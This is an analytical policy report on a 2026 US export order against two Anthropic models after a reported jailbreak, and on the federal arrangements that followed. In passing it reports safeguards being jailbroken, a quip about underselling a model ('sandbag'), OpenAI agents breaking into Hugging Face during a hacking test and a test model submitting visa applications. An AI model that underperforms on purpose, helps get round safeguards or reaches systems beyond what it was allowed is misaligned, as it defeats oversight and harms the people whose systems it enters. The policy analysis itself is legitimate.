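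Three days later Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions, listed as trusted partners, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included large companies and government agencies, and the exemption covered their foreign employees. This avoided the problem that had caused the shutdown, because Anthropic now only had to know which organisation it was serving. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick could change the list at any time. On the day of the exemption, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

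The more powerful model returned first, and Fable 5 stayed off. That sequence is reasonable if officials were mainly worried about who could use a model, since they could check a hundred institutions but not the general public. It also meant that small firms such as Legion had to wait while large companies got access to the better model.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to:

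- look actively for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks certain uses of the model. Tom's Hardware reports that the filter stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, reviewed the safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls. The filter also blocked some legitimate requests, and Anthropic said it would refine the filter over the following weeks.

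Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Anthropic's further plans to give the government access to models and safeguards before release, share information about jailbreaks and set aside resources for joint research. The company was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. An agreed scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides disagreed about whether they were dealing with a cyber weapon or a few minor flaws.

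Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Much of what Anthropic had offered resembled the voluntary scheme in the executive order, but the company no longer had a free choice. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

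Legion then dropped its lawsuit. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", in a comment reproduced in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Dropping the suit was sensible for a company that had its product back, but it left the conflict between Lutnick's letter and the three advisory opinions unresolved, so another developer that received such a letter would have no judgment from this case to rely on.

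### The request and the response

The government's position changed enough between 12 and 30 June that each stage needs its own comparison with what Amodei had asked for.

| | Amodei's request, 10 June | Commerce's letter, 12 June | The settlement, 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Dangerous abilities in four areas, whoever the user is | Foreign access to the models, because foreign military intelligence might obtain them | Jailbreaks and malicious use |
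| Legal instrument | A new statute | An is-informed letter under existing export law | Commitments by Anthropic, with the licence requirement as a threat |
| Scope | Every model above a threshold of computing power | Two models from one company; every foreign person and country | The same two models and Anthropic's future ones; no general ban on foreign users |
| Who decides | Qualified third parties test; the government can block a release in light of the results | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary, after government testers had reviewed the safeguards |

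The letter differed from the request on all four counts. The settlement's target was closer to the request, because it addressed misuse of the models rather than the nationality of their users, and testers now had some part in the decision. But it was still an arrangement with one company, and the commerce secretary could change his mind without meeting any published standard.

Amodei had accepted recalls only with a third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. He wanted the assessment done by a government agency or by government-authorised private testers following fixed standards. Amazon was instead a business partner that had reported a problem, although its researchers had arguably supplied a third-party assessment, since they were outsiders and had found a real weakness. Anthropic got no formal opportunity to contest Amazon's findings before the order took effect.

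Anthropic repeated those conditions in its statement on the night of the shutdown, asking for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had published nearly the same conditions two days earlier, so Anthropic didn't invent them as an excuse after the shutdown, though losing its main product gave it a strong reason to repeat them. By that test, the order was an unintended consequence for Anthropic if its warnings helped cause it, which is disputed.

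The government's best defence is urgency, since neither Amodei's statute nor the voluntary scheme was ready. If Sacks described the danger accurately, waiting for either could have been reckless. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard way to evaluate such risks. Those gaps explain why Commerce used export law, but not why it chose only Anthropic's models if others had the same capabilities.

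### Effects on users and allies

The models were unavailable to the public for about eighteen days. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to "hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so that figure is probably the number of people who could have used it, and far fewer can have come to depend on it. Legion's loss is more concrete, because it had built a product on the model and could no longer offer that product as designed.

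Foreign employees at Anthropic lost access to the company's best models for two weeks or more while the company was trying to repair the safeguards. Organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software also lost access. Ten days before the letter, the executive order had directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for some American operators of critical infrastructure, but not for foreign ones.

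Just Security cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. He called the order "baffling", partly because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on chip sales to China. Just Security also pointed out that making an American supplier cut off US allies conflicted with the memorandum of 5 June, issued a week earlier, in which Trump had insisted that no supplier should be able to cut American forces off from an AI system they needed.

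European politicians treated the episode as a warning about dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis does not think the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies, and says it may have been either a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem. Commerce treated every foreign country alike and Americans lost the models too, which supports his view of the intention. But an ally's cybersecurity team would have lost access whatever the intention was.

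Some customers may respond by buying elsewhere. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that strict American controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and foreign countries to develop their own products, even if those are worse at first. It cites satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment as earlier examples. This is a prediction based on other industries, not a measurement of what Anthropic's customers did. Eighteen days is a short time to replace a supplier, so any move to Chinese or open models would be easier to see in later contract renewals than in June's sales. Even then, an analyst would have to separate the effect of the order from ordinary differences in price and quality.

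## Whether the warnings caused the order

By the Sunday after the export order, critics were arguing that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. If they are right, developers have a reason to keep quiet about dangers they find in their own models. In *American Government Takes Down Claude*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying, perhaps jokingly, that OpenAI now only had to "sandbag" its next release, meaning undersell what the model can do.

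The dispute is about what caused a single decision, so process tracing suits it. However, most of the available evidence comes from press reports and from people defending what they did.

### The claim that Anthropic asked for it

Saying that Anthropic reaped what it sowed can mean three things. Amodei may have asked for the power that Lutnick then used, Anthropic may have frightened officials into acting, or it may have annoyed them so much that they welcomed an excuse to act.

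Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, argues that Amodei requested the power, and goes through a passage of his 10 June essay clause by clause:

- Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a deployment, and it blocked one.
- He wanted it to act in light of a third-party assessment, and Amazon, a contractor that the government trusts with sensitive work, had supplied one.
- He limited the power to four risks, and cybersecurity is one of them.
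- He wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic could go to court like anyone else.

Gyges concludes that Anthropic got what it asked for "letter for letter and word for word" and suspects that the company had mostly imagined such rules applying to open-source projects, academics and smaller firms.

The point about courts is the weakest. Anyone can already sue the government, so if Amodei had meant only that, his condition would have added nothing to the proposal. Courts are also slow. Legion LegalTech sued eleven days after the order, and access returned before any judge had ruled. Anthropic had asked for a "statutory process", which Congress would write into law, and Lutnick's letter didn't follow one.

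Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the essay caused the order. Amodei published the essay on a Wednesday, and Lutnick sent his letter that Friday. Axios wrote on the Wednesday that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. If the administration wasn't seriously considering the policy then, it is unlikely to have adopted it two days later because of an essay.

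Gyges has a better point about prudence. Anthropic kept asking for more government power over AI after the government had changed hands, and anyone who asks for such power ought to think about who will hold it. But that is a criticism of the company's judgment. Lutnick didn't need Amodei's permission for the order, because he used export powers he already had.

Some of Anthropic's opponents rejected the charge too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute both dislike the company's regulatory strategy, but they wrote that the order was "nothing to celebrate", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They predicted that arbitrary, unexplained export controls would make companies delay new models. In a separate comment that Zvi reproduces, Thierer admitted that it was tempting to say Anthropic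 had brought the order on itself, but argued that people should judge the order on its merits. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the order to banning the printing press.

People who want much tighter limits on AI disagreed about the order. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favours an international treaty to stop AI development from escalating, as saying he couldn't yet tell whether it would do good or harm. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took it as proof that a government that hasn't acted in the past may still act in the future. Liron Shapira welcomed the precedent, although he thought officials had carried out the order spitefully and stupidly. So even if the warnings did cause the order, not everyone who gave them would call it unwelcome.

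### What a word count can prove

The Financial Times tried to measure how much Anthropic had warned about AI by analysing official statements, social media posts and articles by the company or Amodei. According to Ars Technica's summary of the analysis, *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), about 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic used in 2026 related to risk, regulation or restrictions. For OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the figure was 0.6.

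This is decent evidence that Anthropic talked about these subjects roughly eight times as often, but not that anyone at the Commerce Department was listening. The categories also combine warnings with requests, and a company can mention risk when promoting its product as having very little of it.

Conflict with the government could partly have caused Anthropic's use of such words, since the company spent much of 2026 in a public dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on its models. If the count continued until the analysis appeared on 22 June, it also included Anthropic's statements about the order itself. The analysis compared only two companies, so any other difference between them, such as their relations with the White House, could explain the result equally well. A count that stopped on 11 June and separated the warnings about Mythos from everything else would be more useful, especially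 if compared with officials' statements from the same weeks.

### Whether officials believed the warnings

The best evidence for the charge is David Sacks's statement the day after the order. He wrote that Anthropic had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked the government to regulate it. He reasoned that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who got past the guardrails would have Mythos. He also complained that playing down a jailbreak didn't fit Anthropic's brand as the AI safety company. So at least one person close to the administration had heard the warnings and was using them as a premise.

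But he wrote this after the decision, while defending it. Some months earlier he had dismissed Anthropic's safety disclosures as part of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). The warnings or Mythos itself may have persuaded him since then, or he may just have found it convenient to use Anthropic's own words against it.

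The timing suggests that the warnings weren't enough on their own to cause the order. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the government's main response over the next two months was a voluntary scheme, though officials had less to restrict while Anthropic was restricting the model itself. They issued the order only after the company had released a public version and somebody had reported a hole in its safeguards.

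### Dean Ball's explanation

Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, puts more weight on the lack of a competent regulator. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) imagines an America with a large drug industry and no Food and Drug Administration. A company that has long wanted stricter drug regulation warns that its new cancer cure is lethal at a slightly higher dose, and supplies it only to approved patients. The government is unsure what to do, so it offers drug makers a voluntary safety review.

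The company then releases the drug without the review, reasoning that it has done its own study and that the review is voluntary. A handful of patients end up in hospital. The company says the benefit to millions outweighs this, but officials remember how much it boasted about safety and no longer trust it. They ban the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from implausibly lax regulation to rules that nearly every expert finds incomprehensibly strict.

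He also argues that a model like Mythos affects state sovereignty, so a company that releases one cannot expect officials to consider only the law. He says many people in Washington saw Anthropic's rapid release of Mythos after the Pentagon dispute as a move against the government.

In this explanation, Anthropic's warnings mattered because they raised expectations, which is not how Gyges thinks they mattered. A flaw that specialists consider ordinary then looked like a betrayal, and there was no established regulator to say which flaws were ordinary. This seems plausible, and it would explain why the two sides disagreed so completely about the same jailbreak.

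The parable is unfair to Anthropic in two ways. The company says that US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the voluntary scheme's procedures didn't exist yet, so it hadn't simply skipped a review. The parable also has patients in hospital, but there is no known equivalent in this case, since Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Ball acknowledges that, four days after the order, it wasn't clear which officials had learned of the jailbreak, how severe it was, how specific their demand was or why Anthropic didn't comply. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he has announced that he is joining OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but his essay is critical of both sides and it is hard to see what OpenAI would gain from it.

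### Amazon's report

If Amazon's report triggered the order, officials should have received it shortly beforehand and treated it as the reason to act. There is good evidence that they did. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Lutnick's letter went out the next afternoon.

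The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says that executives from other technology companies, as well as Jassy, took concerns to senior officials. Some of them may have been competitors, which would make them possible examples of Yandle's bootleggers. But there is no public evidence that they asked for an export order or suggested its wording, and the order disrupted Amazon's own investment. Insider.gr's *Amazon* reports that Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its views on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those conversations.

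The report's content is a weaker explanation for such a severe response. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the order seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that software defenders normally ask. A reader commenting on *The Once and Future Fable 2* fairly objected that attackers can ask the same questions, so Fable's safeguards were supposed to block many harmless-looking requests too. Moussouris may be right that the answers did little harm, but they could still show that the safeguards didn't work as officials expected.

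Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials told Politico that, between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and Bessent had told Amodei he was making a bad decision. If so, Amodei's refusal was a more immediate cause than anything he had published. Zvi points out that the refusal is hard to judge without knowing the demand. Anthropic could probably have blocked one particular technique, as its later filter did, but it couldn't have promised that nobody would ever find another jailbreak.

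### The model's abilities

The warnings might also have had little independent effect because the danger was real. If so, evidence from outside Anthropic should show that the model was unusually capable, and officials should have treated other developers' equally capable models similarly.

Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. According to Zvi, who cites the model's published documentation, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a substantial jailbreak before launch and said it was making progress towards a universal one. Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak is consistent with this but sounds more reassuring. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the new models were probably better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that Anthropic had good reason to release them cautiously.

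The treatment of other models is harder to interpret. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that Amazon had found with Fable 5, yet an administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as threats to national security. Officials may have worried that the jailbreak might eventually expose Mythos's other capabilities. They may also have taken Anthropic's description of its product more seriously than a comparison of the products. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, so acting against one model won't help.

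Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI had talked about risk far less than Anthropic had, yet officials evidently wanted to restrict its powerful model too, which suggests that the warnings don't explain everything. But OpenAI got a request before release, while Anthropic got an order afterwards. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies wouldn't cross the White House. The comparison is therefore better evidence about why the government restricted powerful models than about why it treated Anthropic so harshly.

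### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. This label is for suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

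Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

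On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating the model, even with good motives. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges also rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic, which says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, asked for a rehearing, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s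 Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

Lin's ruling is the strongest evidence that part of the government punished Anthropic for what it said. But it concerns a different department and a decision made before Anthropic announced Mythos. If the Pentagon dispute explains the June order, there should be signs that Pentagon officials took part in the order, or that Bessent or Lutnick had the dispute in mind.

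Those signs are weak. Sacks denied any connection, though he would have had reason to deny one. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the earlier dispute was showing signs of easing in parts of the government when the order came. But the forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* says Hegseth himself linked the two episodes, a link the post considers misleading. His remarks suggest that he liked the order, but they don't show that he helped make it.

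The hostility was also partisan. Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology* reports that Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election while urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris. In 2025 Sacks described the network of "AI doomers", in which he included Anthropic, as "Trump haters". If resentment contributed to the order, it would be hard to tell how much of it came from the warnings and how much from party politics.

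### The lack of a suitable law

The alternatives to export law were also a poor fit, as would be expected if officials used it only because they had nothing better. The Harvard Law Review considers several. Commerce might have put the models' weights on its control list, but the category for weights was supposed to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers can cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology was meant for imports.

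The gap in the law is a good explanation for why a worry about a jailbreak became a rule about foreigners. It doesn't explain why officials acted on 12 June, because the law had been just as unsuitable in May. The administration was also partly responsible for the gap, because it had discarded the rule on weights.

### How far each explanation goes

Amazon's report almost certainly determined the order's timing, and the lack of a better law probably determined its form. Neither explains why officials were so alarmed or why they acted only against Anthropic.

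Anthropic's warnings probably contributed to the alarm. If the company had never described Mythos as dangerous, a report about a few minor software flaws might not have reached the treasury secretary. But the warnings were partly accurate, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the model itself. Little evidence supports Gyges's stronger claim that Amodei's request produced the order. Personal and political hostility is a plausible reason for the harsh treatment of Anthropic, but so far a court has supported that explanation only in the Pentagon case, and another court disagreed. The best way to test both explanations would be to read the messages officials exchanged between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter.

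The order may also have been a justified precaution. A credible tester had told officials that people could get round the safeguards on a version of a model that its maker had once considered too dangerous for wide release. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, and nobody independent could settle the question that day. Taking Fable 5 offline for a few days while someone checked would have been reasonable. The case for barring every foreigner from both models until further notice is much weaker. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who favours export controls on advanced AI, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out". Even so, if officials acted because they believed a true warning, the warning worked as intended and the mistake was in their choice of response.

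## Federal arrangements after the order, June to December 2026

When the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, complied but objected to the government "picking the customers".

Anthropic had already announced a staged release in April, with selected partners getting Mythos early so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Anthropic chose those partners itself. If officials choose them, a bank on the list gets a better tool than a competitor left off it, and the competitor may never learn why. The testing scheme that Amodei proposed in June didn't depend on a list of customers.

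### The unpublished testing framework

The framework for the June executive order's voluntary scheme is dated 31 July, so agencies seem to have finished designing the scheme a day before their deadline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, probably means this document when it refers to a "White House evaluation framework" in its critique of federal AI policy.

Few people outside the government and the companies know what the framework contains. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither side has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Altman nevertheless told Axios in September that OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, and he called the process "productive". He sounded happier than he had in June, although a company that expects to submit more models has good reason to avoid criticizing the reviewers.

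Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. The group then sued, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains on its behalf. By mid-September it had narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which companies take part in a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE;
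- the documents that identify the trusted partners;
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October the government refused to release any records on the AI testing framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said they couldn't release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

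The government had to list the documents it was withholding. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which officials claimed three exemptions. The first covers classified information, the second covers information protected by another statute, and the third mostly covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The third fits a draft executive order from 24 May, also on the list, much better than it fits a finished framework that the White House had planned to discuss with companies in August.

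Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let a developer train its model to pass. But this doesn't explain why the legal authority for the scheme has to be secret. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had also asked the White House to publish the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. A start-up with a promising model also needs to know whether the framework covers it, and can't find out from public documents.

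The government's own testing body has also become less visible. Lutnick renamed it in 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

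Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but outsiders could check for softened or buried findings only if the centre started publishing again.

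### The second wave of warnings

In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement. In it they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, was also one of the four risks in Amodei's June essay.

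The signers of the July statement wanted governments to be able to slow AI development together, which would require ways to check on one another. This was a more modest request than the 2023 pause letter, because a government could agree to it without delaying any models.

The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The danger came from the company's own systems rather than from a foreign customer or a criminal using a jailbreak. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, publicly agreed with him.

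Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally but could hardly do the other two alone. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so coordination would be much safer with the government's approval, and cooperation with China requires the government to take part.

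### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Amodei. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so the commitment of that name in Cato's critique is the accord. Microsoft did not sign, and neither did Amazon, whose researchers had found the Fable 5 jailbreak.

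Each company promised to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
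4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, including the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

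American public companies already have much the same four layers for their accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of independent directors. The six rivals may have agreed so quickly because their lawyers knew this arrangement. But financial auditors follow common standards, regulators inspect their work, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The independent committee may also have limited independence at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace the directors who oversee him.

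In the first layer, the companies promised to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face and suggests that officials had been worrying about such incidents. The four layers contain nothing about pace. The incidents therefore seem to have influenced the text more than the July statement did, though nobody has published the drafts that could confirm this.

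The administration probably understood the request for pacing and disagreed with it. Before anyone signed the July statement, Trump had called off an earlier signing of the June executive order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. CBS News attributes the White House's continued support for advanced AI to a belief that America must outpace China.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Aschenbrenner and others had used "superintelligence" only for machines far more capable than humans, but officials now use it for any AI company's ordinary business. Campaigners who ask for limits on superintelligence will have to explain which meaning they intend.

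### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) dates the announcement to the week after Trump's meeting with the executives. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. Bessent had argued with Amodei in the hours before the June order. The force is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

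Clayton shares the leadership with three other officials. Andrew Ferguson became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that opposed California's SB 1047. Emil Michael is an undersecretary at the Pentagon, which was still fighting Anthropic in court over its decision to blacklist the company.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. The deadline therefore falls around 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".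 The White House said they discussed no new laws or rules.

That week the force's leaders also told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This answers a call in Amodei's June essay for prompt reports of serious incidents. Officials are better placed if they hear about a jailbreak on the day someone finds it rather than from a competitor.

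A company that reports an incident might face government restrictions as a result. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* describes an interview in which Michael vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, on AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. Michael is also building the system through which these companies must report incidents. In June, a report of a jailbreak had led to an export order within a day or so. A cautious lawyer might advise a laboratory to report everything at once, or to describe each incident so blandly that nobody reacts. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by promising leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes. A similar written promise would make Michael's system more useful.

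Michael's statement also changes the reason for the controls. In June Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, whereas Michael's condition is whether a company cooperates. The two can overlap, because a company that refuses to fix a serious flaw may leave its models open to foreign spies. But a company could also refuse to hand over customer records or to drop a lawsuit, and the regulation Lutnick used in June does not cover such refusals.

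Nothing public suggests that Commerce had issued a second order like the June one by early December. But Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the June requirement on Anthropic, and Michael then extended the threat to the whole industry. Michael's threat turned an emergency measure into something companies must expect, which is a modest version of the ratchet Higgs describes.

The federal government had also kept the Justice Department task force set up to sue states over their AI laws. The task force is separate from Clayton's group and predates the second wave of warnings, so neither the July statement nor Amodei's September essay can have caused it. It matters more now because the accord is voluntary. If the department wins its cases, courts could strike down state statutes that bind frontier developers, and the companies' own promises would have to replace them.

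### The December meeting

Members of the force met all six signatories on 3 December and attached some dates to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's summary:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly |
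| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since it will be clear by New Year's Day whether each company has hired an auditor. However, the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may spend January judging each company's controls against whatever that company has written so far. The standards are also "internal", so they could differ across the six companies.

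The second deadline comes less than two weeks before the force's 120 days end. The White House's summary includes no penalty for missing the deadline. But if a company misses it, the officials will know before they decide how the government should handle AI, and they could use the failure to argue for a law.

### The requests and the responses

The accord is only half of the response. The secret framework, the new reporting system and the threat of export controls make up the other half, which differs from the requests in other ways.

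| | July statement and September essay | The accord | The arrangements around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The pace of AI development, especially automated research | Whether each company's models behave as intended | Dangerous models, security incidents and uncooperative companies |
| Legal instrument | International cooperation; coordination within the industry; voluntary commitments to admit evaluators | A voluntary commitment | A voluntary framework, with export law as a threat |
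| Scope | Frontier developers, eventually in every country | Six American companies | Models the government designates, and any company officials consider uncooperative |
| Who decides | Outside evaluators on safety; companies and governments together on pace | Each company, its auditor and its board | Officials, using standards they haven't published |

Of Amodei's proposals, the one for outside evaluators is the closest to what the accord contains. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would expand their work with outside evaluators, and within three weeks of his essay four more companies had promised to use them. This went some way towards what he wanted, but his version was probably stronger, because an evaluator embedded in a laboratory could see a model during development, while an auditor may see only what the company shows it. On pace, the companies agreed only to meet about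 standards, and a shared testing standard would not necessarily slow anyone down.

Amodei signed the accord, so he can't call it an unintended consequence of his warnings. Someone who signed only the July statement could call it one, at least if the accord has replaced the international effort instead of preparing for it. Michael's threat is a clearer case of an unintended consequence, even for Amodei, because he had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and a test of cooperation with no published criteria doesn't provide it.

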